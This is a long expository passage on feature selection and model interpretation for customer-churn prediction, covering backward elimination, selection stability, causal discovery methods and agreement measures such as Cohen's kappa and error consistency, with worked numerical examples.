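Removing a feature and retraining measures what Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance. The "algorithm" is the whole procedure that turns a dataset into a model. Comparing the models trained with and without the feature shows whether that procedure can produce a model that performs as well without it.

Two duplicate features show how far this can differ from one model's reliance on a feature. Suppose that the churn table contains the monthly charge twice by mistake, in columns A and B. A logistic regression with a coefficient of 0.04 on A and zero on B makes exactly the same predictions as one with 0.02 on each, so the data cannot favour one over the other. Suppose that the fitted model happens to put all the weight on A and mislabels 20% of customers. The tests might then come out as follows:

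| Test | Error | Ratio to original |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble A, same model | 30% | 1.5 |
| Scramble B, same model | 20% | 1.0 |
| Remove A and retrain | 20% | 1.0 |
| Remove B and retrain | 20% | 1.0 |
| Remove both and retrain | 26% | 1.3 |

The fitted model relies heavily on A, yet the company could delete A without losing accuracy, because retraining would move the weight to B. Scrambling is the right test of what the present model uses, but a company deciding whether it can stop collecting a piece of data should test removal instead.

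The example also shows why the order of removal is a poor ranking of importance. Backward elimination would discard one copy of the monthly charge early, because the model performs just as well without it. The other copy would then be hard to replace and might be among the last features removed, so two columns with identical information could end up at opposite ends of the ranking.

*On the Consistency of Optimal Bayesian Feature Selection* (2020) points out that methods designed to shrink a model penalize redundant features, which can be counterproductive when searching for biomarkers. A biologist may want to find every gene connected with a disease, including those that aren't needed to predict it.

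A model trained without a column is guaranteed not to use that column, though it may recover some of the same information from others. Methods that select different features for each case lack this guarantee. Lyu (2025), in *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, showed that when one component selects features and another predicts from them, information about the unselected features or the label can leak to the predictor. For example, if the selector always picked contract type for customers likely to leave and technical support for everyone else, the predictor could tell the groups apart by which feature it received and ignore the value. Backward elimination removes the same columns for every customer, so the choice of columns cannot reveal anything about a particular customer.

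### Where one-at-a-time search fails

Backward elimination and forward selection are greedy. They take the best single step at each point and never reconsider it, so they can miss features that matter only in combination. In the earlier example, an outcome occurs exactly when two fair coins differ. We can add a third feature, a witness's report of the outcome that is right 90% of the time.

Forward selection picks the report first, because each coin is useless alone. Adding either coin to the report doesn't improve accuracy, so an analyst who stops there ends with 90% accuracy and misses the pair of coins that would give 100%. Backward elimination drops the report first, because the two coins make it redundant. This is the right choice for a two-feature model, but an analyst who wants a single feature is then left with one coin, which is no better than guessing, while the report is right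 90% of the time.

Anasashvili and Jeleskovic list plus-l-take-away-r, a standard search that avoids some of these traps. It alternates between adding several features and removing several, so it can undo an earlier choice, but it requires fitting the model more times.

Which features are removed early depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data. A logistic regression that adds up the effects of its features cannot represent "the coins differ", so removing either coin would leave its error unchanged, and backward elimination could remove both. With a neural network that had learned the rule, backward elimination would keep them.

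### Unstable selections

Correlated features make the order of removal unstable. If removing the monthly charge worsens the model's performance about as much as removing total charges, the results for a few test customers can determine which feature is removed first, and this changes the set of features that every later round starts from. An analyst can measure this instability by running the selection on many random resamples of the data and comparing the chosen sets.

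Nogueira and colleagues examined 15 published measures of stability and found that none had all five properties they considered essential, such as a constant expected score for random selection. They proposed a new one:

stability = 1 − [average of s²_f over all d features] / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)]

Here k̄ is the average number of features selected per run. If a share p of the M runs selected feature f, then s²_f = M/(M − 1) × p(1 − p), which is zero when all or none of the runs selected it and largest when half did. The index equals 1 if all runs selected the same set and is about 0 for random selection.

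Suppose four runs each select two of four churn features. All four runs choose contract type, two choose monthly charge, two choose total charges, and none chooses months with the company. The variance s²_f is 1/3 for each of the two charges and zero for the other features, which averages to 1/6. The denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the stability is 1 − 0.667 = 0.33. The score is low even though every run chose contract type and one of the two charges, which are similar because both measure what the customer pays. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that account for such similarity and finds that their results differ greatly from those of an unadjusted measure.

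A stable selection method can also consistently choose poor features. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* describes two filters for gene data that were more stable than random selection but less accurate. The filters kept choosing genes with a few extreme values, which barely depended on the patients' diagnoses.

**Stability selection** uses resampling both to choose features and to check the choice. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) run a selector such as the lasso on many random halves of the cases and keep the features whose selection frequency reaches a cutoff. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), 100 repetitions are usually enough, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend a cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9.

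They tested the idea on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They turned all but six of the genes into noise by shuffling their values across the samples. An ordinary lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were all unshuffled, and a version that also varied the penalties at random chose all six unshuffled genes before any shuffled one.

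The method comes with a bound on the expected number of irrelevant features it keeps:

E(V) ≤ q² / [(2π − 1) p]

where V is the number of irrelevant features kept, q is the average number selected per half-sample, π is the cutoff and p is the total number of features. With 4,088 genes, 20 selected each time and a cutoff of 0.9, the bound is 0.12. For the 22 churn features with five selected each time, it is 1.4, which is little comfort in a final set of perhaps four or five. The proof also assumes that the selector does no worse than random guessing and treats all irrelevant features alike, an assumption that fails if some of them are correlated with relevant ones.

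Stability selection can also fail when features are duplicated. If the lasso picks one of the two monthly charge columns at random in each half-sample, it selects each column about half the time, and a cutoff of 0.6 rejects both. As a remedy, Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting how often at least one feature from a related group is selected. Stability selection can also keep several versions of the same feature. In an analysis of ovarian cancer data, *RobustModelMaker* (2026) reports that it kept three versions of one biomarker, CA-125, and two of another.

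### Choosing and scoring on the same data

Feature selection can make a model look better than it is. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, examined reports that a few genes could classify tumours with almost no error. The original researchers had selected the genes using all the patients before testing the classifier, either on the same patients or by cross-validation, so the test patients had already influenced the choice of genes. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the selection inside each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training patients, the error for small sets of genes was no longer zero.

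The bias can be severe when there are many features and few cases. For example, if 50 patients have diagnoses assigned by coin flip and 5,000 genes have random values, some genes will match the diagnoses well by luck. If the analyst picks those genes using all 50 patients, the genes will also match the diagnoses in the parts of the data held out for testing. The cross-validated accuracy will then be high, even though no classifier can predict random diagnoses better than chance.

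*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* describes a milder form, in which the analyst builds the sequence of candidate sets on the training data but uses the validation data both to pick the best set and to report its performance. Backward elimination makes this mistake easy because it produces so many scores. With 1,400 test customers, chance alone moves an accuracy of 80% by about one percentage point in either direction, so the best of several equally good models tends to look slightly better than it is. The analyst can avoid this by testing the chosen model on a further set of customers not used in the elimination, or by using nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire selection inside each training portion.

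### Can importance scores replace retraining?

Instead of retraining repeatedly, many analysts train one model and keep the features with the highest importance scores. Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021) tested this on artificial data in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*. A known decision tree generated the outcome from three features, whose true shares of importance were 80%, 10% and 10%, and three other features were irrelevant. They applied SHAP to XGBoost, a model that adds up many trees fitted in sequence. In the noisier version of the data, with 5,000 cases, each irrelevant feature received about 11% of the total SHAP importance, while the two weaker relevant features received 11% and 15%. CART and Optimal Trees, which each fit a single tree, gave the irrelevant features almost no importance.

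Dunn and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that XGBoost, with or without SHAP, is ineffective for feature selection. They work at Interpretable AI, the company behind Optimal Trees. Their test used a tree-shaped rule, which favours methods that fit a single tree. The average scores still ranked the three relevant features on top, so the methods failed to separate weak features from useless ones. SHAP may have described the model correctly, since a model that has fitted noise does use irrelevant features.

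More recent work has moved to ranking tests and real data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) measures the probability that a random informative feature outscores a random uninformative one, which does not require useless features to score zero. The largest new comparison is by Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026), in *SelectArena*, who ran 14 selection methods and a random baseline on 71 real datasets. They limited each selection to one hour and trained five types of model on the chosen features. To test whether methods reject useless features, they added columns of random noise equal to half the number of original features. Some of their results were:

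| Method | Error reduction compared with random choice | Seconds per 1,000 features | Stability | Share of selected features that were not added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-test (filter) | 22.8% | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Random forest importance (embedded) | 26.2% | 45 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Lasso (embedded) | 20.9% | 2,371 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Forward selection (wrapper) | 18.2% | 27,903 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
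| Leave-one-out (wrapper) | 13.0% | 6,305 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Backward elimination (wrapper) | 11.4% | 27,019 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Random choice | 0% | 0.006 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Random forest importance gave the best predictions, so importance scores from a black box can be good enough for choosing a useful set of features. They were less good at rejecting noise, as Dunn and colleagues would expect, but CART was worse, at 0.71. The F-test rejected noise well partly because this noise was easy to reject. The added columns were unrelated to everything else, whereas irrelevant features in real data are often correlated with relevant ones.

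Backward elimination did poorly mostly because it ran out of time in 46.9% of runs, and Schäfer and colleagues then discarded features at random until the set was small enough. Time would not be a problem for a fast model on the churn data, since 253 fits take less than an hour if each takes under 14 seconds.

The result for leave-one-out is more informative, because random choices completed only 7.5% of its runs. This method removes each feature once, retrains, and keeps the features whose removal hurt performance most. It probably does poorly because both copies of a duplicated valuable feature score zero, so it can discard both. Backward elimination avoids this by retraining after every removal, which accounts for most of the 253 fits.

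## Asking what causes the outcome

Backward elimination can show that a churn model predicts worse when the technical support feature is removed, but not whether giving customers technical support would make them stay.

### Changing the input and changing the world

The question "What happens if this feature changes?" can mean two things. An analyst can change the model's input and watch the output, or the company can change the real service and watch the customers. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) formally separates the true features of an object from the inputs to the algorithm. The inputs always cause the output, because the model calculates the output from them. The real feature may not cause the real outcome, and sometimes the outcome causes the feature.

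Suppose that a company has 1,000 customers, and half of them are about to move house. Of the movers, 70% will leave the company, compared with 10% of the settled customers. Technical support has no effect on leaving, but 90% of settled customers buy it and only 10% of movers do. The company has no record of who is about to move, so its data look like this:

| Customers | Settled | Movers | Leave | Share who leave |
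|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with support | 450 | 50 | 80 | 16% |
| 500 without support | 50 | 450 | 320 | 64% |

A logistic regression and a random forest trained on these records would both learn to predict that customers without support will leave, a rule that is right for 740 of the 1,000 customers. Even if a quirk in another feature made the forest break this rule for ten customers, the two models would agree on 99% of them all. If an analyst changed the support column to "yes" for everyone, the average predicted probability of leaving would fall from about 40% to about 16% in both models. But if the company actually gave everyone free support, 400 customers would still leave. The models agree because they learned the same misleading association from the same records, so their agreement is not evidence that support keeps customers from leaving.

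Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, describe an algorithm that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The hospital's policy was to send patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The pattern was real and would help predict deaths under that policy, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home could kill them.

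### Causal graphs and the Markov boundary

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Most methods require the graph to be acyclic, which means no path of arrows leads back to where it began. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A.

The Markov boundary of an outcome normally consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents. If the outcome is flu, contact with an infected person is a parent, a cough is a child, and dusty work is another parent of the cough. Dusty work alone is no evidence of flu, but it makes a cough weaker evidence of flu. A model that has all three features needs no others, as long as flu has no other parents or children and the cough has no other parents.

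The best predictors can therefore include effects of the outcome. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with two causes and two symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise

Each noise term has a variance of 1. A model that uses only the causes X₁ and X₂ has an average squared error of 1, because it cannot predict the noise in Y. Each symptom is a noisy measurement of Y, so adding one cuts the error to 1/2 and adding both cuts it to 1/3.

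A selection method that keeps whatever improves prediction will keep effects of the outcome along with its causes. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. The estimate may be good, but giving a student a few extra points will not change how long she studied. In churn data, a customer who has decided to leave might first switch to a monthly contract. Contract type would then predict leaving partly because the decision to leave caused the switch.

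### Learning a graph from data

Constraint-based methods build a causal graph from tests of statistical independence. The best known is PC, which takes its name from its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line.
2. Test whether each joined pair is independent, first without regard to other variables, then with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then two, and so on. Whenever a pair turns out to be independent, remove its line and record which variables were fixed.
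3. Find every trio in which A and B are both joined to C but not to each other. If C was not among the variables held fixed when the line between A and B came off, draw arrows from both A and B to C.
4. Direct any remaining line for which the opposite direction would create a loop or a new pair of arrows of the kind in step 3.

Step 3 works because two independent causes, A and B, stay independent when the analyst doesn't hold their shared effect, C, fixed. If C were instead a shared cause of A and B, or a link in a chain between them, A and B would be associated unless the analyst held C fixed.

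PC usually leaves some lines undirected. Suppose that, among customers with the same contract type, whether a customer leaves is independent of how many months they have been with the company. The data then fit a chain from months through contract type to leaving, the reverse chain, and a graph in which contract type causes both. PC returns one partly directed graph that represents all three, so the analyst has to choose among them using other knowledge, such as which event came first.

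*A fast PC algorithm for high dimensional causal discovery with multi-core PCs* (2015) lists three assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are fixed. Under faithfulness, the data contain no independences beyond those that follow from this condition. Causal sufficiency requires the data to include every common cause of any two measured variables.

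Faithfulness fails when causal effects cancel out. For example, technical support might make customers less likely to leave by pleasing them, but more likely to leave by raising their bills. If these effects cancel out, support and leaving look unrelated. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but with a limited number of cases, the test can also miss the relationship when the effects nearly cancel. Researchers therefore often assume a stricter condition, strong faithfulness, which *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) examines.

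How much this matters depends on the number of variables. In *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) proved that PC finds the right lines as the data grow, even with very many variables, if each variable has few neighbours and the data are Gaussian. But *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) describes strong faithfulness as a real limitation with many variables, because in bad situations it is plausible only if the number of variables grows more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size.

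Causal sufficiency fails in the example of the 1,000 customers. The company has no record of who is about to move, so PC would find that support and leaving are associated and join them with a line. Under causal sufficiency, that line would wrongly mean that one causes the other. According to *Quantum-enhanced causal discovery for a small number of samples* (2025), hidden variables are unavoidable in most real problems and can make PC's results unreliable. A related method, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for hidden variables and can mark a hidden common cause with a two-headed arrow.

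Score-based methods instead search for the graph with the best score. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, which in one form is

score = log-likelihood − (k/2) log n

where k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of cases. The first term rewards a graph that fits the data, and the second penalizes extra arrows. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes the addition that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it removes arrows for as long as removals raise the score. This resembles forward selection followed by backward elimination, with arrows in place of features. At each step, GES treats all graphs that imply the same independences as one candidate, since the data cannot tell them apart.

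With unlimited data, GES finds the right group of graphs if the true graph has no loops, the data include all common causes and faithfulness holds. The score must also suit the data. For example, it should assume linear effects and Gaussian noise only where these are reasonable. GES avoids PC's long series of yes-or-no tests, in which an early mistake can affect later steps, but it needs much the same assumptions about causes. It would also draw an arrow or a line between support and leaving.

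### Relationships that hold across environments

Data from several settings provide another kind of evidence. If an analyst knows all the direct causes of an outcome, the relationship between those causes and the outcome should stay the same when anything else changes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this into a method for finding causes. It needs data from at least two environments, such as two regions or the periods before and after a price change:

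1. For every possible set of features, fit a regression and test whether its coefficients and the size of its errors are the same in all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Report only the features that appear in every remaining set.

If the sets that pass are {contract type, monthly charge} and {contract type, months}, the method reports contract type alone. The guarantee is

P(reported features ⊆ true causes) ≥ 1 − α

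where α is the error rate of the test, often 5%. The proof is short. The set of true causes passes the test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, a feature outside it cannot appear in every remaining set.

The guarantee requires that the way the outcome arises from its causes be the same in every environment. A rival's special offer in one region would violate this. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and the features. The guarantee does not require faithfulness, and the analyst does not need to know what differs between the environments.

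The method protects against false causes by returning few causes. With a single environment, even the empty set of features passes, so the method returns no causes. It also has to test every possible set of features, an exhaustive search that backward elimination avoids.

A model that uses only some of the causes can predict poorly. In the example with two causes and two symptoms, Kostin and colleagues consider two training environments that differ only in X₁. Invariant prediction then returns only X₁. If X₂ shifts in a new setting, a model based on X₁ can have an arbitrarily large error. They also found that no set of features passed the test on real gene-expression data with many hidden influences.

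### Causal readings of Shapley values

The difference between changing an input and changing the world also leads SHAP researchers to disagree about which values to fill in for features not yet "known". Lundberg and Lee's definition takes these values from similar cases, while the common shortcut takes them from any case.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the shortcut is right and the definition is wrong. Suppose that a model's output is simply its first input, and that the second feature always has the same value as the first, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the definition gives the second feature a Shapley value of 0.25, although the model ignores it, because learning the second feature's value reveals the first. The shortcut gives it zero. Changing one input of a program doesn't change the others, so zero is the right answer if the question is what this model does.

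*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes explanations that reflect how features affect one another in the world. In its example, season affects temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Standard SHAP with the shortcut gives season no credit. The paper's version calculates what the model would predict on average if someone set the season and the temperature changed in response, so season gets credit for its indirect effect.

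Suppose that each extra degree adds ten predicted rentals, and that temperatures average 16°C over the year, 8°C in winter and 17°C in autumn. On a day at 13°C, the model predicts 30 rentals fewer than average, whatever the season:

| Day at 13°C | Shortcut: season | Shortcut: temperature | Causal: season | Causal: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | −30 | −40 | +10 |
| Autumn | 0 | −30 | +5 | −35 |

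The causal values show that 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Season gets half of its indirect effect because Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added, and season adds nothing when temperature is added first. A variant that always puts causes before effects would give the winter day −80 for season and +50 for temperature. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the two methods may depend on context.

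Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. The causal version requires at least a partial causal graph, and if the graph is wrong, the credit will be too. It also still explains the model's prediction rather than the outcome. In the example of the 1,000 customers, it would give technical support full credit for a lower predicted risk because the model uses support, even though support doesn't keep any customers from leaving.

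### When a dependence plot shows an effect

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw one for the monthly charge, an analyst sets every customer's charge to $60, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. She then repeats this at $70, $80 and so on:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(x, other features of customer i)

Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the same formula as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate a causal effect from observational records. The plot therefore shows the effect of the feature on the real outcome if the model predicts well and the other features meet two conditions:

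- None of them is an effect of the feature in the plot.
- Together they block every "back-door path", a route between the feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the feature. Such a route usually runs through a common cause.

The churn data violate the first condition for the monthly charge, because a higher charge raises total charges, which the plot holds fixed. The 1,000 customers violate the second condition for technical support, because moving house affects both support and leaving, and the company has no record of who moved. The plot would show the risk of leaving dropping from 64% to 16% with support, even though support has no effect. Adding more features does not always fix this. Holding fixed a shared effect of two variables makes them associated, as with flu and dusty work among people who cough, and this can open a path that was closed.

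Zhao and Hastie tried the plot on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that air pollution caused none of the other predictors and that those predictors blocked every back-door path. Plots from a random forest and two other tree-based models suggested that pollution made little difference to prices until it reached a high level, where prices dropped. One of the models behaved erratically just below that level. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal or came from a factor missing from the data. Training more models on the same data could not settle this, because the data would still lack any such factor.

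### Do causal features predict better in new settings?

One practical argument for causal features is that they should keep working when conditions change. In the example with two symptoms, suppose that the symptom X₃ reads higher by t for every patient in a new hospital. The error of the model with all four features rises from 1/3 to 1/3 + t²/9. The model without X₃ still has an error of 1/2, so it becomes the better choice once t exceeds about 1.2. The model with only the causes still has an error of 1, so it beats the full model only when t exceeds about 2.4. Causal features therefore protect against large shifts but give less accurate predictions under small ones.

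Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on real data from 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, they trained models in some settings and tested them in another. They sorted each task's features into groups using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. For diabetes, four of the 25 features counted as causal (sex, education, marital status and former smoking). These four belonged to a wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features, which also included obesity because it may be both a cause and an effect of diabetes. Six features, including high blood pressure, counted as effects of diabetes.

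The main results come from 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both the old and the new settings, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. The drop in accuracy from old to new settings was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks, and smaller with causal features in only one, where the causal model again predicted the same outcome for everyone. Adding features that the outcome affects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks that had such features.

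Automated methods did no better. Invariant prediction returned at least one cause in 1 of 6 tasks, PC in 4 of 14 and FCI in 1 of 14. In one task, PC classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

Nastl and Hardt may have sorted some features wrongly, so they repeated the tests with single features moved and with 500 random sets of features per task. The only exceptions came from the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Models for that task did better in the new setting when they were not given the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the results do not contradict the theory, but the results suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in tables of this kind.

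Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that this was not a fair test of causal features. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income-prediction task, had relationships with the outcome that changed greatly between settings. A complete set of true causes should have a stable relationship with the outcome, so either the labels were wrong or hidden variables interfered. Many of the non-causal features were stable. When they reversed the non-causal relationships in the new setting of an artificial dataset, the causal model performed better.

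The reply explains the results well, but it doesn't much help an analyst who must choose features before she has data from the new setting. She faces the same uncertain labels and hidden variables as Nastl and Hardt did. The artificial dataset shows that causal features can predict better, which nobody disputed, but not how often real conditions change that way. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derive a similar condition for a useful benchmark: the non-causal correlations must reverse or become much weaker in the new setting.

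Other evidence is mixed, even in papers that favour causal methods. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) applies an invariance-based rule learner to six datasets with Nastl and Hardt's labels. The learner picked more causal features than its ordinary version on four of them, but this measures agreement with the labels, not accuracy in a new setting. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) offers a proof that a model with only causal inputs is the best protection against the worst possible shift, but in its generalization experiments, the version with all the variables did even better.

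Kostin and colleagues suggest a method for analysts who can get a few labelled cases from the new setting. They train one model on each plausible set of features using the old data, then use the new cases to reject the models that do badly. If two models differ in average error by Δ, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ new cases. A large shift makes bad models easy to spot, so causal knowledge helps most when ordinary models fail worst. When the models differ only slightly, no method can reliably pick the better one from so few cases, but picking the worse one adds little error.

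### Causal selection and ALICE

Anasashvili and Jeleskovic considered causal feature selection for ALICE but left it out. They wanted a method that was simple to use, and they wrote that Python, the language of ALICE, lacked the established causal discovery libraries available in Java, R and MATLAB. They did mention causal-learn, a promising Python library. It implements PC, FCI and GES, so a lack of software is no longer a good reason to leave these methods out.

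Doubts about their reliability are a better reason. PC found no causes in ten of Nastl and Hardt's 14 tasks, and the customer records that ALICE uses come from a single company and a single quarter, so invariant prediction has no obvious environments to compare. A company that wants to know whether free technical support keeps customers could instead offer it to a random half of those who lack it. In the earlier example, about 64% of the 500 such customers would leave with or without the offer, so the experiment would show that the offer makes no difference, which the company could not learn from the agreement between its two models.

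## Measuring how far two models agree

Comparing two churn models can show whether they pick out the same customers and whether they make the same mistakes. Each of these needs its own measure.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which both models give the same label. It can be high even when the models' predictions are unrelated. Suppose two models each independently pick 10% of customers at random and predict that those customers will leave. On average, both predict staying for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of customers and leaving for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%.

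Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for comparing two human judges, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements, and pₑ is the share we would expect if both raters kept their overall answer rates but answered independently. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Anasashvili and Jeleskovic borrow an example from Sim and Wright, in which two clinicians give yes-or-no ratings to 39 cases:

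| | Clinician 2: yes | Clinician 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1: yes | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Clinician 1: no | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 26 | 13 | 39 |

The clinicians agree on 33 of the 39 cases, so pₒ = 0.846. Independent raters with the same totals would both answer yes in (24/39) × (26/39) = 41.0% of cases and no in (15/39) × (13/39) = 12.8%, so pₑ = 0.538. Kappa is therefore (0.846 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538) = 0.67, which means the clinicians achieved two thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance.

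A widely used scale from Landis and Koch (1977) would label a kappa of 0.67 "substantial" agreement. Its labels are "slight" (up to 0.20), "fair" (up to 0.40), "moderate" (up to 0.60), "substantial" (up to 0.80) and "almost perfect" (above 0.80). These cut-offs are arbitrary, and how much agreement is enough depends on the purpose. A kappa of 0.67 might be good for two doctors reading difficult scans but poor for a credit model and its surrogate. Small samples also make the labels unreliable. With 39 cases, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.91, which covers everything from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

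### When one answer is rare

Kappa can change greatly while percentage agreement stays the same. Suppose that the clinicians still disagree on six cases, but "yes" is now rare:

| | Clinician 2: yes | Clinician 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1: yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Clinician 1: no | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Total | 5 | 34 | 39 |

They again agree on 33 cases, but chance agreement has risen to 0.815, so kappa falls to 0.17. Real studies show the same effect. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares how commercial recommendations from different AI providers fail. It reports 95.1% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.29, because one category dominated and chance agreement was 93.0%. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and kappa was 0.00. Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every case the same score and the other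 does not, because observed and chance agreement are then equal.

Some researchers regard this as a flaw and use other corrections. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports two of them alongside kappa. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that both answers are equally common, which fixes chance agreement at 0.5 for yes-or-no ratings. Gwet's AC1 uses 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers, so its chance agreement shrinks as one answer becomes rare. The four measures compare the two tables very differently:

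| Measure | "Yes" common | "Yes" rare |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| PABAK | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Nobody can observe chance agreement directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that it is derived from a model of how raters would answer if the agreement of interest were absent. The paper also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is estimated rather than repairing kappa.

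The low kappa is useful to a company that wants to know which customers to call. In the second table, at least one clinician answered yes in seven cases, but both answered yes in only one of them. In the first table, both answered yes in 22 of 28 such cases. Percentage agreement doesn't show this difference, and AC1 is higher for the second table, even though the clinicians agreed less often on yes. If an analyst publishes all four counts, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

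### Shared skill and shared mistakes

Kappa has another limitation when the raters are predictive models. Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right, so a high kappa on their predicted labels does not show that they have anything else in common.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, address this with error consistency. They record only whether each model is right or wrong on each case, and apply Cohen's formula to these records:

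error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here c_obs is the share of cases on which the models are both right or both wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. With only two possible labels, two models that are both wrong must have given the same label, so c_obs equals percentage agreement and only the correction for chance differs.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 customers leave, and that two models are each wrong about 50 leavers and 50 stayers. The number of mistakes they share could be anything from 0 to 100:

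| Shared mistakes | Percentage agreement | Kappa on labels | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two models share ten mistakes, the number we would expect if they erred independently. Kappa on the labels is still 0.64, which counts as "substantial" agreement, because both models predict the real outcome well.

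Geirhos and colleagues developed the measure to find out whether image-recognition networks work like human vision. They compared 16 networks with human observers on line drawings, silhouettes and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks' mistakes were even more alike than the people's. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed images.

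They concluded that networks and humans probably use very different strategies. Similar errors would not have shown that the strategies were similar, because similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. Their example is two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same output by different procedures. Churn models can likewise assign the same labels using different features.

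### Copied answers, ceilings and uncertainty

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. Imagine that one rater copies the other's answer with probability p and otherwise answers independently, with the same overall answer rates. The raters then agree on all the copied answers and, by chance, on a share pₑ of the rest:

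pₒ = p + (1 − p)pₑ

Putting this into Cohen's formula gives κ = p, so kappa is the share of copied answers. For error consistency, matching answer rates means that the models are equally accurate. We would see a value of 0.56 if one model copied the other's success or failure on 56% of customers and was right or wrong independently on the rest. Neither model actually copies the other, but this description is easier to picture than "moderate agreement".

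A difference in accuracy between two models limits how high their error consistency can be. Suppose one model is 95% accurate and the other 75%. Even if the better model errs only where the worse one does, only one of them is right on 20% of cases. Then c_obs is 0.80, c_exp is 0.725, and error consistency is 0.27, the highest possible for this pair. If one model is perfect, error consistency is zero whatever errors the other makes. A low value for a strong black box and a weak simple model may therefore reflect only the gap in accuracy, so an analyst should report both accuracies with it.

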